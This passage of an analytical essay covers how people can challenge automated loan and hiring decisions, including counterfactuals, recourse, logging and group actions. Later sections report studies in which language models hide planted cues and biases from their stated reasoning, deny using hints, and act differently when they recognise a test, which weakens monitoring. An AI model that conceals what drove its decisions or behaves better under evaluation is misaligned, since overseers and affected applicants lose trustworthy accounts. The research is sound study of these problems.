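Their example for counterfactuals has a single input, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is x, and the bank approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. But the bank's faulty model estimates 2x when x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the bank refuses her. Someone at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52, and the bank approves the loan. The refused applicant can fairly complain that a nearly identical person got a better result. But both true probabilities are below 0.5, so the bank should have refused both people, and its only mistake was to approve the other person.

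The proof is sound, but explanations could still trigger a review. If two people deserve the same decision and get different ones, exactly one of the decisions is wrong, so a reviewer would have good reason to look at both files. But it is hard to know when two people deserve the same decision, because every cut-off separates some people who are nearly identical, such as applicants with 209 and 210 points. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that conflicting decisions like these can be a starting point for a challenge, though they consider them a very weak signal.

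Their demonstration on German loan data is less persuasive than the proof. A decision tree refused someone who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 38 marks more. The tree was right about 68 percent of the time, while 70 percent of the applicants in the data were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. A bank's validators should reject a model like that, so the example is weak evidence of how often such absurdities occur in models that banks use.

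The paper proposes three kinds of evidence that should be able to reverse a decision. The first is a false entry in the applicant's record, if correcting it would change the result. To find out, she would get *what-if access*, which would let her submit a limited number of altered inputs and see the model's outputs. But an altered input paired with its output is a counterfactual, so the applicant with the misrecorded payment would win with a counterfactual and a bank statement. The paper's conclusion therefore holds only for explanations without outside evidence. What-if access matters mainly because the applicant, rather than the bank, would choose which changes to test.

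The second kind is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models disagree about the person. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 equally good models, and 38 of them would approve her. If refusal is correct, 38 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 62 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 38 percent chance of being wrong about her.

However, the disagreement among models doesn't establish that the bank was wrong to refuse her, which is the same gap that the researchers find in counterfactuals. If refusal is correct, the models that would have approved her are the ones that are wrong. The disagreement does show that the result depended on an arbitrary choice among models, which is a good reason for a person to look at her case again.

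The third kind is *overruling evidence*, new facts that would change the decision. The researchers prove that basing ideal predictions on more information does not increase wrong decisions on average. But the theorem assumes the bank has the extra information about every applicant. An applicant with a new job contract will send it in, while one who has just been told they will lose their job probably won't say so. A bank should consider new evidence, check it, and ask about what is missing.

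Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out challenges to unfair rules, so their argument does not cover cases like Kenji's. They also think the GDPR arguably gives people access to all three kinds of evidence. This is fairly convincing for false entries and new facts, because the regulation lets people obtain their data and express their point of view. A right to learn what rival models would have decided is harder to find.

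### Why recourse advice fails

People whom a bank rightly refused still benefit from good advice, because they can plan around it. The advice can fail if the bank changes its model before they reapply and the new model gives less weight to what they improved. The advice can even cause the change. Gunnar König and colleagues showed in 2025 that when many applicants follow the same recommendations, they alter the data on which the bank trains its next model. That model may then refuse the people who followed the advice. A bank could limit this problem by promising to approve applicants who follow its advice within a fixed period.

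Nobody can follow advice to become three years younger, and someone caring for a disabled child may be unable to follow advice to work longer hours, even if most people could. Counterfactual searches also often treat inputs as independent when they are not. An applicant who changes employers to earn more will have less time in her current job, which would have lowered her score by 15 points on the earlier scorecard. Huang and Grote describe work by Karimi and others that recommends actions instead of altered inputs, using a model of how each action affects everything else. Their method requires reliable knowledge of causes, which a lender may not have.

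The advice may also improve the score without reducing the risk. In the United States, for example, a relative can add someone to an old credit card account, which may lengthen her credit history without making her more able to repay. If the bank lends to her and she defaults, both are worse off. If enough people lengthen their histories this way, the bank will probably stop relying on that input. Advice is safer when it concerns things that affect repayment, such as reducing other debts.

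### Checking that the explanation describes the real system

An applicant who receives a plausible explanation usually can't tell whether it describes the model the bank used to reject her application. The bank might have explained a newer version, made a mistake, or lied.

Letting people put what-if questions to a model would help a little. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes this as a legal right that people could use before going to court, without seeing inside the model. Huang and Grote propose something similar, with case workers to help people choose their questions. An applicant could first submit her own file unchanged. If the score differs from the one in the bank's records, something is wrong. But a firm could rig the service to return her original score for that file and use a cleaner model for all other queries. Huang and Grote accept that firms would have to limit the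 number of queries, since outsiders could otherwise reconstruct the model or infer other people's data.

A better safeguard is for the firm to log the inputs, model version, score, cut-off and any human intervention when it makes the decision. An inspector could then run the archived model on the logged inputs and see whether the score matches. To stop the firm from swapping models later, a regulator could hold a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Leonelli would also log each step of the reasoning for use in audits and appeals, but this works only if the decision passes through an explicit structure such as a Bayesian network.

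The EU's AI Act will generally require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the dispute between CK and Dun & Bradstreet lasted more than five years.

A court or regulator can demand the model itself, even when the firm claims trade secrecy, and compare it with the explanation. This is the strongest check for an individual, but it is slow and normally begins only after someone complains. An independent auditor can examine thousands of decisions that nobody has complained about. But the firm often chooses and pays the auditor, and an audit in March does not show which model the firm used in June. A log that an authority can inspect seems the best of these remedies for a single disputed decision, with audits to check that firms keep their logs honestly.

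### Whether readers and reviewers notice errors

Even a true explanation may not help people notice mistakes. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants who saw the inner workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

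In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

These results give reason to doubt that explanations make people more critical. But the participants had no personal stake in an apartment's price or a stranger's review. A refused applicant knows her own history and has a strong motive to find a mistake, so she might be better at spotting one, especially in her own data, though neither study tested this.

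The evidence on human reviewers is mixed. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that lay participants who predicted defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score did worse than the score alone and could not judge how accurate it was. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers who screened calls to a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

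One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline workers were experienced and had other information about the families. A bank employee who sees only the model's score and its explanation has little to compare them with. Time also matters. Someone who must review 200 decisions in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each.

Financial regulators have begun to express similar doubts. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They thought it more important to retain overall accountability, and wanted firms to assign responsibility for the whole process. Another version of the article names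 Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the FSB.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) records the view of banks and insurers that AI agents challenge the idea of keeping a "human-in-the-loop". Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring outcomes. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members warned that keeping a person in the loop may become "increasingly strained". The FSB published 12 proposed practices for AI on 10 June. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's recommendations on oversight. The FSB (2026) took comments until 22 July, including on whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI.

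Officials at the European Banking Authority took a different position in the same week of May. The authority's head of digital finance says in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) that when banks use AI for credit assessments, people should check the results at many points in the process, not only at the end.

These positions conflict more over routine checking than over appeals. A person who approves thousands of outputs a day will probably defer to the model. Someone who handles appeals sees far fewer cases, and the applicant may bring evidence the model never had, such as a bank statement. Making a senior manager responsible for the bank's whole lending system does not replace that review, because the manager will not normally reopen an individual application. The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the decision and access to the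 underlying record.

### How often challenges succeed

Figures on how often people use explanation rights and win are scarce. The closest source is Stewart's collection of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Challengers who obtained no evidence about the system won 1 of the 11 cases that had ended, while those who obtained at least partial evidence won 101 of 109. Six of the eight losses in the second group were claims against online platforms, which American law largely shields from liability for content that users post.

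This large difference doesn't show that access to evidence causes people to win. Stewart acknowledges this, and also that a single researcher classified all the cases. Two features of the method probably widen the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if challengers could make specific, testable claims, so stronger cases were more likely to count as having evidence. The collection also includes regulators' settlements above $50,000 and formal findings, which count as wins by definition. The overall success rate of 85 percent is therefore a very poor guide to the chances of an ordinary person who complains to a bank.

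Evidence on data errors is better, though old. For a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people check their credit reports with a researcher's help. About a quarter found a mistake that might affect their credit score. Four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change to their report, and about one in twenty of all participants had a score change by more than 25 points. The study suggests that a challenge is fairly likely to succeed when people can see their record, know the facts and have a procedure for correcting errors, though people who check their reports without a researcher's help may do less well.

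An explanation does not fix the other problems that Stewart argues can make a challenge fail: there is nowhere to bring it, the reviewer has no clear standard, or nobody corrects the record after a win.

### Challenges by groups

Some rules are unfair in ways that no one person's explanation can reveal. The bank discussed earlier, for example, refused twice as many women as men because of its rule about job changes. A consumer body, union or regulator can look for such patterns across many decisions.

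The American case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, shows how individual and group evidence can work together. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's complaint, the company's software immediately rejected an applicant over 55. She applied again the next day with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. The Commission alleged that the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, and the company settled in 2023 for $365,000. Stewart attributes the case's success to patterns across applicants, but the applicant's two applications exposed the age rule through the kind of counterfactual test that Stewart recommends.

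Consumer bodies could run such tests systematically. Suppose a consumer body sends a bank 200 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's surname. The bank approves only one application in 30 of the pairs, and in 24 of those it approves the one with the surname common among the majority. If surnames made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 such tests. But sending false applications to a real lender could be unlawful, so the consumer body would need legal permission or a what-if service.

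Groups can also pool records that people obtain individually. In 2018, two German campaign groups asked people to request their files from the credit agency SCHUFA and donate copies. Journalists analysed a few thousand of them and found that some people had poor scores even though their files contained no negative information. Because volunteers are not a representative sample, the project could not establish how common such cases were.

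In Europe, BEUC wants an explanation to be the first step towards a complaint to a market surveillance authority. It would require a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to say why quickly. Organisations can also complain to these authorities, and the EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved consumer bodies sue on behalf of groups under both the GDPR and the AI Act. These routes spread the cost of experts and lawyers, which few refused borrowers could afford alone.

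The main weakness of group actions is that refusal letters, even when pooled, contain nothing about the people a firm accepted. A consumer body still needs a regulator or court to obtain that information. Like bank supervision, group actions also do little for someone affected by a one-off error, such as a misrecorded phone bill.

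## When a language model states its own reasons

A scorecard or tree ensemble produces only a number, and somebody has to turn that number into reasons. A large language model can read the whole application, decide it, and write the applicant a paragraph explaining why. That paragraph is more output from the same opaque model, and it may not describe what produced the decision. The legal experts in the explanation dialogues might well have preferred it anyway, because it is in plain words and suits the individual case, and several of them wanted text instead of charts.

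A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and calculates each from all the text before it. If it writes "refused" before its reasons, the reasons can't have caused the refusal. If it writes the reasons first, they can affect the decision, because they are part of the text from which the model calculates it. But that text also includes the application, so a surname or a spelling mistake can affect the decision without appearing in the reasons, or affect which reasons the model writes.

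Developers call the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer a *chain of thought*. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to write a long chain of thought, usually in a separate passage that the customer does not see. A refused applicant would normally receive only the answer, but an inspector can compare both the chain of thought and the answer with the model's behaviour.

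### Planting a cue

Researchers seldom know what caused a model's answer, so they test its stated reasons by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A), and in another, the prompt suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue.

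Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2025 with two reasoning models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes that study and extends it to twelve models that anyone can download. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switched to that option.
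4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

In Anthropic's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so thoroughness is not a sign that an explanation is faithful. When further training rewarded a model for exploiting cues, it exploited them more often but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

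Young put 498 questions to the twelve models and collected 10,276 answers that had switched to the planted option. The share that acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its result. The type of cue mattered a great deal, and so did the way of counting:

| Planted cue | Acknowledged, by the stricter count | Acknowledged, by the looser count |
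|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the stricter count, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. For the looser count, any telltale phrase was enough, and a panel of three models judged only the remaining cases. The difference matters because a model can mention the professor's opinion, appear to work the problem out independently, and still arrive at the professor's answer. An applicant who reads such reasoning would learn that the opinion was in the file but not that it decided the case.

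DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent by Young's stricter count, nearly twice its result in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of a model's faithfulness. The firmer finding is that every model sometimes failed to mention a cue that had apparently changed its answer. Even then, the cue may not have been the cause, because a model whose answers vary between runs may pick the suggested option by chance, leaving no influence for its reasoning to acknowledge.

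The gap between the two texts is larger. A rough keyword count found the cue in about 87.5 percent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the visible answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its private reasoning and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 influenced answers in a similar way. The cue appeared only in the private reasoning in 55.4 percent of them and in neither text in 11.8 percent. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the visible answers may just be too short to include much. Either way, a bank that keeps only the letters it sends loses the more informative record, which is the model's private reasoning.

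Asking the model directly does not reliably fix this. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models denied that a question contained hints, even though they used those hints in their answers.

Some researchers think these experiments prove less than they seem to. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This has some merit, because any short account leaves things out, and a model influenced by a cue might still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly. But an applicant most needs to know which factor changed the result. The CJEU requires an account of the principles "actually applied", and a letter that omits the decisive one would hardly meet that standard, even if the rest were accurate.

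### Loans and job applications

Exam questions have right answers, so a planted cue is easy to recognise as an improper influence. For loan or hiring decisions, researchers instead change a fact that should make no difference and check whether the decision changes.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés with different names and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated candidates almost equally across race and gender. When the prompts included realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

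The researchers then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's reasoning never mentioned either characteristic. Some of these decisions may have changed only because they were borderline and any small edit could change them, but the overall gap of 10 to 11 points is too large for that to explain all of them. The instruction not to discriminate may also have made the models less likely to mention race. That would be a problem for an employer that adds such an instruction and then relies on the reasoning to check that it worked.

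*Biases in the Blind Spot* reports a similar case in lending. When the researchers added one sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one response, but wrote in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 invented applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where religion changed the decision, only 12.4 percent of the responses gave it as a reason.

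An effect of 3.7 points means that religion made no difference to most applicants. It is still a serious problem for a lender, because American law forbids lenders from discriminating by religion, and each letter would have cited a lawful, accurate figure.

The study also partly solves the problem that an inspector must think of a factor before testing it. A second language model reads a sample of applications, suggests factors that might affect the decisions, and writes pairs of applications that differ only in the suggested factor. The program tests each factor on more and more pairs and discards any that the model under test openly gives as a reason. To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The program detected 85 percent of these planted biases. It cannot find a factor that the second model never suggests,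 or determine whether a factor that the tested model leaves unmentioned is legitimate.

Models differ in how often they mention a given factor. GPT-4.1 mentioned one factor related to race in 6 percent of its ordinary responses, and Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5 percent. In loan decisions, however, Grok tended to note an applicant's background and add that it was irrelevant. An auditor who searched for such remarks would find many but would not learn whether they were true.

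### Whether writing the reasons affects the decision

Karvonen and Marks found some evidence that reasons given before a decision could improve it, even if they are incomplete. When three leading models answered only yes or no, the description of one employer produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An employer therefore couldn't count on written reasoning to keep its decisions fair.

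*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measures how much individual reasoning steps matter in 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. A step is *necessary* if the answer changes without it, and *sufficient* if it produces the answer alone. If the answer depends on the reasoning, most steps should be necessary and few sufficient. In the general-purpose models, fewer than 18 percent of steps were necessary. The study calls such reasoning decorative. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained specifically to reason, 74 to 88 percent of steps were necessary on five of six tasks.

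On the sixth task, medical exam questions, only 24 percent of o4-mini's steps were necessary. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to check a diagnosis by reading the model's reasoning. But the measure probably exaggerates the problem for decisions like loans. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant for three reasons, any one of which would be enough. Removing one would not change the result, so the measure would count none of them as necessary, even though all three are genuine.

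### The comparison with a judge's opinion

Reasons that fail to describe the cause of a decision might still justify it. A judge may start with a hunch and then look for law to support it, but lawyers and higher courts assess the written opinion, not the hunch. Górski's case for justification relies on much the same comparison. For a language model, the argument would be:

1. Good written reasons justify a decision, whatever first produced it.
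2. A judge's reasons can do this because they bind later cases, other people can check them against the record, and someone answers for them.
3. A language model's reasons can meet the same three conditions.
4. They can therefore justify a refusal even if they don't describe its cause.

The premise that good reasons are enough, whatever caused the decision, holds for judges only until someone proves an improper cause. If a judge took a bribe, the judgment is open to challenge however well the opinion reads. Such proof is rare, partly because nobody can hold the trial again with only the defendant's race changed. Anyone with access to a language model can make that comparison in seconds, so there is much less reason to presume that the model's stated grounds were the real ones. Credit law also limits the premise, since American and European lenders must describe the factors that actually counted.

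**Binding later cases.** A judicial opinion commits the court in later cases. If a judge holds that a debt ratio of 45 percent is too high, the next borrower with that ratio can hold the court to that ruling unless the judge explains why the cases differ. A language model normally handles each file separately, so what it writes about one applicant doesn't affect the next. In the example about religion, the model gave opposite decisions on the same ratio.

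A bank could impose consistency itself. Suppose 300 refusal letters give a debt ratio above 40 percent as the main reason, and the bank finds 70 approved applicants with higher ratios. It could either reconsider the refusals or identify what distinguished the 70. The model could easily write a distinction for each of them, so a person would have to decide which were real. Alternatively, the bank could turn the reasons into fixed rules and apply them to everyone. The rules would then be an interpretable model that made the decisions, and the language model would only read the files and draft the letters.

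Checking the stated reason against the file works better. A reviewer can confirm that the debt ratio is correct, that the bank's policy mentions it, and that the law allows it as a ground. This catches invented facts, a familiar fault of language models. It would not have caught the problem with religion, though, because the ratio in both responses was accurate and relevant. The reviewer cannot check from the file whether a true reason was enough to settle the case.

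Courts deal with this partly through argument. By the time a judge writes an opinion, the losing side has made its best points, and an opinion that ignores them is more likely to be appealed. A loan applicant usually hasn't made any arguments when the model writes its reasons. If she replies afterwards and a person reconsiders the file, the process is more like a court's, but the model's paragraph is then only the first step.

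Judges answer for the reasons they give, because they sign their opinions and other people can criticise or overrule them by name. A language model has no position to lose, and its replies to questions about its reasons are also of uncertain faithfulness. The bank is legally responsible for the outcome, but that doesn't mean anyone has vouched for the reasons. A loan officer could do so by reading the file, testing the draft reasons and signing them only if she would have refused the loan on those grounds. American supervisors have given banks little help in deciding who should do this, since their guidance on model risk leaves out generative AI.

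The argument therefore supports using language models to draft reasons only if an accountable person adopts or rejects them before they reach the applicant. A judge's opinion can justify a decision because of features of the court around the judge, and the bank would have to build its own version of those features.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the calculation itself, in a field called *interpretability*. As a language model processes a file, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Karvonen and Marks used activations to show that race influenced the decisions the models explained in neutral terms.

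They first ran each model on invented scenarios about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, that roughly tracks race. They then changed every list of activations, v, as follows:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here v·u is how far the list lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If files from white candidates average 4 on this scale and files from Black candidates average 10, the edit sets every file to 7 and changes nothing else. The researchers made the same edit for gender.

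The edit typically reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The edit also worked on résumés without names that revealed race, where the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network. Since the researchers had found the direction in unrelated scenarios, this is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and using it in their decisions. An employer that only removed names would have missed this.

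To use this method, an investigator needs access to the model's internals and a suspicion about what to look for. A more ambitious aim is to trace a decision back through the model's parts to find what influenced it. The obvious parts to examine are *neurons*, small units that each combine many inputs into a single number. But Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to separate a model's activity into pieces that are easier to interpret.

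More recent work challenges that view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons described a model's activity as compactly as the cleaner pieces did, and they used neurons to trace what caused particular outputs.

If this holds up for larger models, investigators could study a model's own parts instead of a second network that only approximates them. But a list of active neurons is far from being a reason. If a trace of one refusal identified 200 neurons, with labels such as "money owed" and "names common in South Asia", the applicant could do nothing with it. A court would need an expert to explain who chose the labels, how often each neuron does something else, and whether the model would have approved the application without the neuron for names. Even a perfect explanation would establish only what caused the refusal,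 and the court would still have to decide whether the bank had good grounds for it.

The trace would be more useful as a lead. An auditor who noticed the neuron for names could change the surname in the file and rerun the model, and a judge would understand that result without knowing about neurons. But the auditor would need the model's parameters to make the trace, which the providers of most leading commercial models keep secret.

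### Tests that a model can recognise

If neither the stated reasons nor the internals give a usable account, a supervisor could rely on testing the decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sent 14 language models more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, its 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model had no significant gap. Getting these results did not require reading the models' reasoning. But one version's result did not predict the next version's, and the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found appeared only after they made the prompts more realistic.

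A language model may also respond to signs that a case is a test, such as details that look artificial, whereas a scorecard awards the same points in an audit as in ordinary business. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often write that they recognise a test and speculate about its purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor such systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. Weaker monitoring would make it harder to tell when a model has reacted to a test.

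Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did. When the stated purpose was wrong, results moved substantially in the other direction.

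Other results are less reassuring. Investigators who examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during Anthropic's audits connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts. The figure fell to 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the task measured behaviour.

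These studies concern software agents, not loans or job applications, so they don't establish that a language model would treat applicants more fairly during an audit. But the possibility is hard to dismiss, because pairs of résumés that differ only in a name are a well-known test for discrimination, and OpenAI's results suggest that a test's recognisable purpose matters more than the fact that it is a test. Slack and colleagues imagined a dishonest firm that builds a detector for a regulator's queries. A language model could produce a similar effect without anyone at the firm intending it.

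Developers now treat this as a limit on fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses it as such, and combines fixed tests with monitoring in use and simulations of deployment. A bank could do the equivalent by mixing test applications in with real ones, in the same format and at the same rate, or by comparing its real decisions across groups. Real decisions are better evidence because they contain nothing the model could recognise as a test. But American lenders generally may not ask applicants for a credit card or car loan about their race, so a bank would have to estimate it from names and addresses, and would get it wrong for some of the people it most needed to count.
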